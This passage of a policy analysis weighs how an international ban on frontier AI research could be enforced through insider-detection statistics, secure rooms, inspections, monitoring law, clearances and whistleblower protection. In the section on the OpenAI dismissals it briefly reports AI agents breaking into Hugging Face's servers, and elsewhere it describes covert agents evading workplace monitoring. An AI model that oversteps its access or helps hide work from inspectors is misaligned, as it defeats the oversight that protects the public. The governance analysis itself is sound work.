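P = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

where P is the share of flagged people who are guilty, b is the base rate (here 0.001), h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate.

A second check can raise the share of flagged people who are guilty. Suppose inspectors give the 216 people another equally accurate check whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. It flags about 13 of the 16 violators and two of the 200 innocent people, so about 86 percent of those flagged twice are guilty, up from about 7 percent after the first check. In the formula, h² and f² replace h and f. But about seven of the original 20 violators now escape.

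The improvement is so large because each flag multiplies the odds of guilt by h/f, which is 80 in this example. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 12 after one flag, and reach about 6 to 1 after two.

But workplace checks are rarely independent. A researcher with a sick child may leave early, let the work computer sit idle all afternoon and log in at midnight. The badge, network and device records would all flag the same innocent person for the same reason. If one in five of the 200 innocent people also failed the second check, 40 of them would remain, and the share of correct flags would fall from 86 to 24 percent. Careful violators who keep normal hours could also pass both checks.

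Inspectors would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a badge log and an expert's reading of the code. Baker and colleagues take this approach to verifying large-scale AI computing, proposing six largely independent layers that draw on the chips themselves, separate devices attached to them, and people.

The detection rates from the simulated offices described earlier give worse results than the assumed check.

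| Check | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Violators flagged, of 20 | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed check | 80% | 1% | 16 | 200 | 7% |
| Two independent checks | 64% | 0.01% | 13 | 2 | 86% |
| *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* | 81.4% | 4.5% | 16 | 900 | 1.8% |
| *Insight-LLM*, CERT release 4.2 | 96.8% | 4.8% | 19 | 960 | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 10.1% | 20 | 2,020 | 1.0% |

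Only the hybrid test counted people, so the last two rows treat error rates for individual cases as if they applied to people.

Google's Facade system looks far better, with a false alarm rate below 0.01 percent per user per day. Among 20,000 researchers, that could still mean up to two false alarms a day, or about 500 in a working year. Even if Facade caught all 20 violators, as few as 4 percent of the year's flags might be correct. The 1 percent in the first example has to cover the whole monitoring period, which is hard for software that runs every day to achieve.

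Nobody knows what share of researchers are violators. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk, warns that organisations tend to underestimate insider activity because the most capable insiders may never be found. If 200 of the 20,000 researchers were violators, about 45 percent of the people flagged by the assumed check would be violators, but if only two were, the figure would be less than 1 percent.

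Because the flags are usually wrong, they could justify a closer look at someone but not punishment. If each review took two working days, two full-time reviewers could handle all 216 cases in a year. The hybrid system's 900 or so cases would require about six more reviewers, and several hundred more innocent researchers would have to explain themselves.

### The case for secure rooms

The best argument for secure rooms is that they would make it harder to secretly use a leading AI company's resources for forbidden research, even if few people were caught. Such a company is the best-equipped place to do this research because it has thousands of chips, a large body of working code and colleagues who can spot a mistake. A researcher who used those resources for restricted work inside a monitored room without personal devices would leave a record. To avoid that, they would have to work elsewhere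 with far fewer resources. If Barnett's trend continues, the gap between a home machine and a company cluster will matter more every year.

The rule would also prevent violators from answering questions from the covert project during the day. They would have to remember useful details until the evening, because they couldn't photograph or message them. A group of five part-timers would struggle to find hours when everyone was free and awake, and some of them would probably get tired of the arrangement.

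Secure rooms could also add to the ban's deterrent effect. Scher expects criminal penalties, social stigma and lost investment to cut total effort on frontier AI research to about 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the ban.

Such a fall in research effort would make a limit on chips last much longer. Scher and colleagues' trend implies a drop from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, that drop would take about 25 years at 10 percent of the effort and 250 years at 1 percent. Those figures are probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers might concentrate on the most promising ideas and AI systems could replace some of the people who stopped.

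Scher's estimate covers the whole ban, and nobody knows how much of the effect would come from secure rooms. Even a modest contribution could matter. If other checks gave a violator a 10 percent chance of getting caught each year, and the rooms raised that to 15 percent, the risk over five years would grow from 41 to 56 percent. That might be enough to deter someone with a good career and a family.

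### Moving home or abroad

The obvious way to avoid a controlled workplace is to do the forbidden work elsewhere. A violator working at home has limited time and equipment, but one who moves to a country outside the agreement could work full time, perhaps with a government's chips.

In a post on LessWrong, MIRI's governance team warns that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful leaving could greatly help a country outside the agreement. Member states might also secretly send research there. Secure rooms could give researchers who dislike them another reason to leave.

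MIRI proposes making it unattractive to leave. Under its draft treaty, people and companies from member states would not be allowed to fund, teach or otherwise help prohibited research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, and governments would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to certain countries. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work.

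These measures would do more to keep researchers from leaving than secure rooms would, although a host country outside the agreement might refuse to hand over those who left. Secure rooms would at least make a departure easy to notice, because an inspector can spot an empty desk more easily than research done at home in the evening. Whether the departure matters depends largely on access to chips, which the coalition would refuse to sell to countries that had not joined.

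### Projects that never declare themselves

A secret state project would never register its laboratory, so the workplace rule could affect it only by making experts harder to borrow. If Luan is right that fewer than 150 people can lead this kind of work and a project recruited 50 of them, a third of the world's top experts would have to explain their absence. A project that trained its own people, or needed only occasional advice, would not cause such absences.

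The amount of hidden hardware could be very large. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China slow AI development together. The group estimates that China could secretly obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The middle estimate equals about 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of later discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten, using a different method, reach a similar scale and think roughly a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced may have no traceable owner.

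Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice any effort with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice small projects, especially those that try a new approach to AI with a few people and ordinary hardware. Secure rooms at declared companies would do little about either kind of project.

### Hiding forbidden research in a secure room

Secure rooms could even help a government or company cheat. Today, an intelligence service might wonder why an AI company was moving its best researchers into a shielded, phone-free building. If the law required such buildings, the move would look like compliance, and the staff would already be used to secrecy.

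Access for inspectors should be a condition of operating a secure AI workplace. Any such workplace that the owner had not registered would then be a violation in itself, whatever went on inside. Inspectors could start by checking whether a workplace was registered, which is much easier than determining whether a piece of research was illegal.

The draft treaty allows surprise visits, known as challenge inspections, but they would be too rare for routine checks. A host country must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need more than 500 years to visit the more than 10,000 secure areas that Fisher counts in American businesses. They would choose sites based on evidence, but 24 hours' warning is long enough to erase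 a small experiment.

Even a well-founded inspection request could fail for political reasons. The treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As written, this seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that nobody has ever requested one.

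Permanent inspectors would be more useful. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, usually two per plant. Inspectors who worked in an AI company's building every day could enter a room without first persuading a council that something was wrong. Without that right of entry, a requirement to use secure rooms might do more harm than good.

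### When AI systems do the research

All the estimates about hours and people assume that humans do most of the research, which is quickly becoming less true. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes most of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also describes an internal test of research judgement, in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Its choices matched the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

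Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, points out that producing more code does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount, because other parts of the work can become the bottleneck. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instant, the work could go at most twice as fast unless other tasks also sped up. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions about Anthropic.

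The actual speed-up is harder to measure. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on AI use gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. By August, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

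AI lets a covert researcher get more work out of each unobserved hour. Someone who spends an hour every evening giving tasks to five AI agents, each of which then works for eight hours, gets 40 hours of work from them. The agents can keep working while the researcher is in a secure room, and the researcher's badge records would show nothing unusual.

Scher argues that once AI systems are good enough at research, a covert project will need only chips and a capable model. Computing power would then matter more than people. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make AI-driven progress about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be about 36 times slower. Rules about phones at work would not slow a project run by AI agents by a comparable amount.

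Secure rooms would still have an important use, because their walls, locks and device rules also make AI models harder to steal. A covert project needs a model, and the best ones belong to declared companies. The project could instead use a model that anyone can download, but it would start further behind. If research is automated, protecting models may become a better reason to build secure rooms than watching researchers.

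### What secure rooms add to other checks

Whistleblowers can reveal places that inspectors don't know about, including homes and secret laboratories. Their tips can also make badge and computer logs much more useful than they are for searching everyone. Suppose a tip suggests that one person in a team of 50 is doing restricted research. The base rate in that team is 20 times higher than among the 20,000 people, so the share of people flagged correctly by the same check would rise from 7 percent to about 62 percent.

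*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers in its sample acted for apparently moral reasons and that 57 to 67 percent suffered retaliation. The sample came from lists of notable whistleblowers, so it leaves out people whose reports went unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year, which is sooner than most companies could build and accredit a SCIF.

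Code review could catch a team whose managers had ordered forbidden work, but only if the code reaches the reviewer. A secure room makes that more likely by keeping private laptops out.

Chip monitoring covers both human and AI researchers, as long as inspectors know where the chips are. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, so the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000. Monitoring would also miss the small machines that the draft treaty lets people keep at home, and a secure workplace would not reveal how its employees used those machines.

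## Surveys and legal record: privacy, clearances and the cost to research

A government that wants researchers to work in secure workplaces needs enough of them to stay and needs courts to accept the monitoring. Many employees already work with badge readers and monitored computers. Private employers can introduce these fairly freely in the United States and less freely in Europe, but a government that ordered them would face tighter limits. The restrictions would probably do the most harm to foreign researchers, who might lose access to their own work, and to employees who want to report a violation.

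### How common workplace monitoring is

About two-thirds of US workers report some form of electronic monitoring, according to a national survey of 1,273 workers in July 2024 (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024, *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*). Lin, Horowitz and Fry (2024), in *Most Americans Feel Good About Their Job Security but Not Their Pay*, report on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 employed adults in October 2024. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) gives results from an official survey of all member states.

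| What the employer monitors | Share of workers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Work phones, tablets or computers | 52% of regular users | Hertel-Fernandez, US |
| Staff on camera | 45% | Hertel-Fernandez, US |
| Start and finish times | 54% | Lin and colleagues, US |
| Working hours, automatically | 37% | Joint Research Centre, EU |
| Entry, exit or movement by card | 36% | Joint Research Centre, EU |
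| Staff on camera | 14% | Joint Research Centre, EU |

These are workers' own reports. Most US employers do not have to disclose monitoring, so some respondents may not know they are monitored, and others may wrongly believe they are.

AI researchers are probably used to some of this monitoring. In Europe, employers in information technology and other office sectors make heavy use of software that records computer activity. But in the Pew survey, 40 percent of workers with a degree said their employer tracked their hours, compared with 64 percent of those without one, according to Workplace Insight's *Workplace monitoring is a fact of working life in the US*. Highly educated staff might therefore find a badge log a bigger change than monitoring software on a laptop.

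In the same survey, 69 percent thought their employer monitored them an appropriate amount. They were describing ordinary monitoring, which seldom includes a phone ban or a foreign inspector.

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed ten forms of monitoring in the EU data. Recording computer activity had little or no link to worse working conditions, but cameras, wearable sensors and location tracking were associated with less autonomy and more intense work. Employers use these methods most often in industries such as transport and mining, so the jobs themselves may explain part of the link. Still, inspectors have a reason to rely on computer records where they can and to use cameras sparingly.

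Hertel-Fernandez similarly found that monitoring workers thought was there to support them had no clear link to poor well-being, while monitoring for discipline did. A research ban would put AI researchers under disciplinary monitoring, because its purpose would be to catch violators. ADP Research, a payroll company's research arm, surveyed nearly 38,000 workers in 34 countries and territories for *People at Work 2025* (2025). Almost a third felt constantly watched, and they reported more stress and lower productivity than the others.

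Telling workers how they are monitored takes little effort and is popular. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *What Do Workers Want?* (2025) describes a poll in which workers discussed monitoring with one another and with experts before giving their final opinions. Among the 170 who completed the poll, there was strong support for a right to more information about how employers monitor them.

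AI researchers have another reason to dislike detailed monitoring records, which their employers could use to automate the researchers' jobs. In *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), US workers became less willing to share monitoring data after being told that it could train AI systems to replace their expertise. A research ban could reduce that worry by forbidding companies to train models on the records.

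### What threats to quit can show

Axios' *Many tech workers would quit if employer recorded them* (2022) reports a Morning Consult poll from that May. About half of the tech workers whose employers did not monitor them said they would resign rather than accept facial recognition or audio or video recording. More than half of the tech workers polled said they would turn down a new job at a company that used such methods.

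Such answers are weak predictions, because people can say they would quit without having to do it. In January 2025, 51 percent of US workers said they would resign if their employer ordered them back to the office. By that December the figure was 7 percent, according to HR Dive's report on a survey of 1,000 people by the careers company MyPerfectResume. Workers' views of office work probably changed much less than that. In the later survey, 74 percent expected to have no more power to demand flexibility in 2026 than in 2025, which suggests that many threats to quit depend on how easily people can find another job.

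AI researchers can find a new job more easily than most people, so they could carry out a threat to leave a single company with strict rules. A national rule would apply to its competitors too, so researchers who wanted to avoid it would have to change fields or move abroad. The polls did not ask about that situation. If 7 percent of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies left, 350 people would go. As MIRI warns, even a few departures could matter a great deal, and a poll cannot show who would leave.

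### What European law allows

The leading European case concerns a Romanian sales engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, who had set up a Yahoo Messenger account for customers at his employer's request. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him for using its computers for personal purposes. In September 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect his private life. The company had banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned him that it might read his messages.

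Under the ruling, national courts must ask whether the employer gave notice in advance, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. They must also weigh the employer's reasons, the consequences for the employee and the safeguards against abuse. A research ban could meet most of these conditions with a clear law and a published policy. Recording every researcher's screen all day would be harder to justify if reviewing their code would expose the same violations.

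The European Court of Human Rights has accepted secret monitoring when an employer had a specific suspicion. In 2019 it upheld a Spanish supermarket's use of hidden cameras for ten days after large stock losses. Inspectors would therefore have a stronger legal position if they collected basic logs from everyone and recorded screens only after a suspicion arose.

Data-protection regulators can also fine companies for excessive monitoring. In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a small property company €40,000. Its software took regular screenshots and counted an employee as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement. Cameras also filmed the staff continuously, with sound. CNIL pointed out that someone who is not touching a computer may be in a meeting or on the phone.

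Recent EU legislation does not settle how a research ban could work. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt, limits automated monitoring, but only for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders.

### What US law allows private employers

US federal law generally lets a company monitor its own computer systems for business reasons or with employees' consent, but a few states require notice. Since May 2022, New York employers have had to tell new employees in writing that their email, phone and internet use may be monitored, and get a signed acknowledgement. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $3,000 for a third. Connecticut and Delaware have similar rules.

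California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, extended its consumer privacy law to employees' data in 2023. Regulations in force since January 2026 also require larger companies to assess the privacy risks of some automated profiling of staff. These rules add paperwork, but a company could install monitoring software and still comply with them.

Some states protect what employees do in their own time. Colorado generally forbids employers to dismiss people for lawful activities off the premises and outside working hours, with exceptions such as conflicts of interest. In 2015 the state's supreme court ruled that this did not protect Brandon Coats, a paralysed man who used medical marijuana at home, because federal law still prohibited the drug. By the same reasoning, a researcher who broke a federal research ban at the weekend would have no protection. Colorado's law would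 still protect a colleague who taught evening classes, so the ban should define restricted research precisely enough for employers to tell the two activities apart.

### When the government orders the monitoring

The US Constitution limits the government and mostly does not restrict private employers, but its limits apply when the government tells employers to search their staff. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered rules under which railway companies tested crews' blood and urine after serious accidents. It treated the tests as government searches even though private companies carried them out. It still upheld them because they helped protect the public from drunk or drugged crews.

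That is a useful precedent for a research ban, since the railways did not need to suspect a particular driver. But the tests followed specific events, whereas monitoring software runs all day and may record private conversations. The purpose of the testing also matters. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the court rejected a public hospital's programme of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and giving the results to the police. If researchers could go to prison for breaking the ban, their lawyers would argue that the monitoring was a police search that needed a warrant.

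Inspectors would also need legal authority to enter the building. Since 1978, US safety inspectors have generally needed a warrant when a business refuses to let them in, except in some closely regulated industries. Congress's 1998 law on chemical weapons also requires a warrant for treaty inspections when a site's owner refuses entry. A law for AI workplaces could make regular inspections a condition of a licence, but courts would have to decide whether AI research was regulated closely enough to allow this.

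### Why a signed consent form is not enough

Many researchers have already agreed to let their employer monitor their work computers for the uses it described. That agreement does not clearly allow the employer to give their keystrokes to an inspector who answers to several governments, perhaps including a rival government, and whose findings could lead to a criminal trial.

A consent form also counts for less when nobody can realistically refuse to sign it. Someone who dislikes one company's monitoring can look for work at another, but a treaty could require the same monitoring at every company in the field. European regulators already doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by their own employer. EU law also lets companies process data without consent when a law requires it, but that law must be proportionate. A researcher also cannot consent for the friends and colleagues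 whose messages appear in the records.

Putting the monitoring in a treaty would not remove the constitutional problem. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the US Supreme Court overturned the military trials of two civilian wives of American servicemen stationed abroad. The government had relied partly on agreements with the host countries. According to the lead opinion, no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution. Congress would have to pass a law limiting what inspectors could collect and how prosecutors could use it, and monitoring under that law would have to survive a court challenge.

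### The plan to require clearances for AI cryptography

The National Security Agency is considering tighter restrictions that could require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The agency also wants to see significant code-breaking results before anyone else. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

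The agency's concern has some basis, because leading AI companies told it that they had made unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Clearances would address that risk by limiting access to the results to vetted people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's right to decide how companies handle such research.

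Critics object that the rule would exclude foreign researchers. US clearances normally require citizenship, and the companies employ cryptographers from many countries. Wheatley reports that cybersecurity experts warn foreign staff might be unable to continue projects they had written themselves. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters story, adds that the government could classify a foreign cryptographer's results and deny that person access to them. Companies would have to seek waivers or give the work to American staff.

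Theoretical research is also difficult to police, because a mathematician can work on paper and researchers in other countries can make the same discovery. Employers often need clearances for staff on sensitive government projects, but Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody could "maintain a monopoly over math". The US government tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

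Research into weaknesses in encryption is somewhat easier to police when it depends on a company's AI model, because the company can restrict the model and record what researchers ask it. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted this use by customers and their own staff. Researchers could still use foreign models, and by some estimates the best Chinese ones are about 90 days behind.

A research ban would not need clearances for most AI staff. A clearance is a judgement that someone can be trusted with secrets, and a trusted person may still break the ban. Keeping secure AI workplaces outside the classified system would make access easier for foreign inspectors and let foreign researchers work in them.

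### Foreign researchers and background checks

A broad clearance rule could affect a large part of the field. As of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Not all of them would be ineligible, because many have become US citizens and some always were. But people with Chinese degrees make up a large and growing share of the field, and China is the main country trying to recruit them.

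In June 2026, foreign staff at Anthropic lost access to two of the company's newest models for 18 days because of their citizenship, whether or not they had done anything suspicious. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

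Just Security recommends vetting people according to what they can access. Most staff would need only a basic check of their legal status and government watchlists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also face questions about travel, business and contacts in countries of concern. The few who could copy a model would face the closest vetting. Defence and semiconductor companies have used similar plans for decades to control foreign employees' access to sensitive technology.

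This approach is fairer than a nationality rule, and it could help identify high-risk researchers under a ban. Companies might still have to keep Chinese nationals out of some tests, because US policy under weapons technology rules is to deny licences for them.

Background checks also raise legal problems. When a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life, it must explain the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A counterintelligence investigator may not want a suspected spy to read that report. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the check and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but a researcher who lost a job over a secret recommendation would have little to challenge.

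The Supreme Court has given the government wide freedom to check people who work at its own facilities. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), 28 contract staff at a NASA laboratory, including scientists and engineers, objected to questions about drug treatment and to open-ended questions for people who knew them. The court upheld the checks, partly because the government was managing its own operations and the law protected the answers from disclosure. Checks on researchers at private AI companies would have the same protection against disclosure, but the government would not be managing its own operations.

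### Security against speed

AI companies have a commercial reason to resist slow, closed workplaces. AsiaOne reports that some OpenAI employees who raised security concerns with executives and the board concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and cited its recent actions as evidence that its programme works.

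Both statements can be true, because a company can spend a great deal on security and still reject the measures that would slow its researchers most. The staff complaints suggest that companies will not adopt secure rooms voluntarily if their rivals work without them. A research ban could ease this competitive pressure by imposing the same rule on every declared company, although companies in countries outside the agreement would keep their advantage.

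Estimates of how much secure rooms slow research are largely guesswork. When Volkov and colleagues considered having auditors work in secure rooms, the smallest productivity loss they mentioned was 20 percent. At that rate, a company with 500 researchers in such rooms would lose the equivalent of 100 researchers' work. The true figure would depend on what each researcher does. Someone who writes code on a company cluster all day might hardly miss their phone, but the restrictions would immediately disrupt someone who relies on public code, outside collaborators and evening work from home.

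Factory workers in Bernstein's study produced more when managers could not watch them, which suggests that constant observation could reduce researchers' output more than the secure rooms themselves do. The polls of tech workers suggest that audio and video recording in particular could hurt recruitment. A company could measure both effects by moving some teams into device-free rooms before others and comparing their experiments, resignations and accepted job offers.

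Some of the lost speed would be intentional, since a ban is supposed to slow certain research, but slowing permitted work as well would do harm. One of Reuters' sources said the cryptography pause at Anthropic left researchers extremely frustrated after about two months. Secure rooms might be in place for years, and they would affect people working on medical imaging as much as anyone tempted to break the ban.

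### The OpenAI dismissals

Monitoring and secrecy rules can also discourage the people most likely to expose a violation. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a dismissal is a security matter or retaliation. In early October 2026 the company dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

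OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

The researchers gave different accounts of what happened:

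- Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the stated reason was opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she later asked the IT department to remove it, which it did not do.
- Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

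The three also denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to a news site. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals were discouraging colleagues from speaking up, and they feared the company would use the case to limit outside auditors' access.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping an investigation private, and the researchers have good reasons to defend their reputations. The email dispute does show a weakness in monitoring records. A log could prove that Wang's account opened the mailbox, but it would look the same whether she had misused her access or still had it because IT had not acted on her request to remove it. To judge the case, an outsider would also need to see records of the permission and the removal request.

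The case could discourage other employees even if OpenAI is right. A researcher who knows that monitoring software records every file transfer may hesitate to prepare evidence for an inspector, because the company could treat that as a violation. Government secrecy can have the same effect. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, experts who know about the encryption weaknesses have promised to keep them secret. If they spoke publicly, they would risk losing access to the most important development in their field.

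### Reporting from inside a closed workplace

Existing laws give AI whistleblowers some protection. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids leading AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report certain catastrophic risks to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. A 2016 federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to a US official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

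A researcher who gave a secret training method to an inspector from an international body could be sued for reporting what the ban prohibits, because the inspector is neither a US official nor the researcher's lawyer. The law implementing the agreement would have to explicitly protect such reports, including mistaken ones made in good faith.

Staff would also need a way to report concerns from inside the workplace. Inspectors could provide a phone or computer in the secure area, set up so that the employer could not monitor it, and let staff show them a document without taking it out of the room. They could also interview a random selection of researchers in private every month. If they interviewed 25 out of 500 each time, a colleague who saw someone leave for an interview would not know whether that person had been picked at random or had asked for it. An internal hotline would be less useful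 if managers were directing the restricted research.

Employers would still need to dismiss people who steal secrets. A reasonable rule would let a company suspend someone's access at once but require it to notify inspectors before dismissing anyone who had reported to them. The company would have to give the inspectors the relevant logs and permissions, and an independent person would decide whether the report was the real reason for the dismissal.

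Foreign researchers would need particular protection, because losing a job can mean losing the right to stay in the country. People on H-1B visas, which many US technology companies use to hire foreign specialists, usually have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. An independent review that took six months would come too late for them unless the government let them stay during the review.
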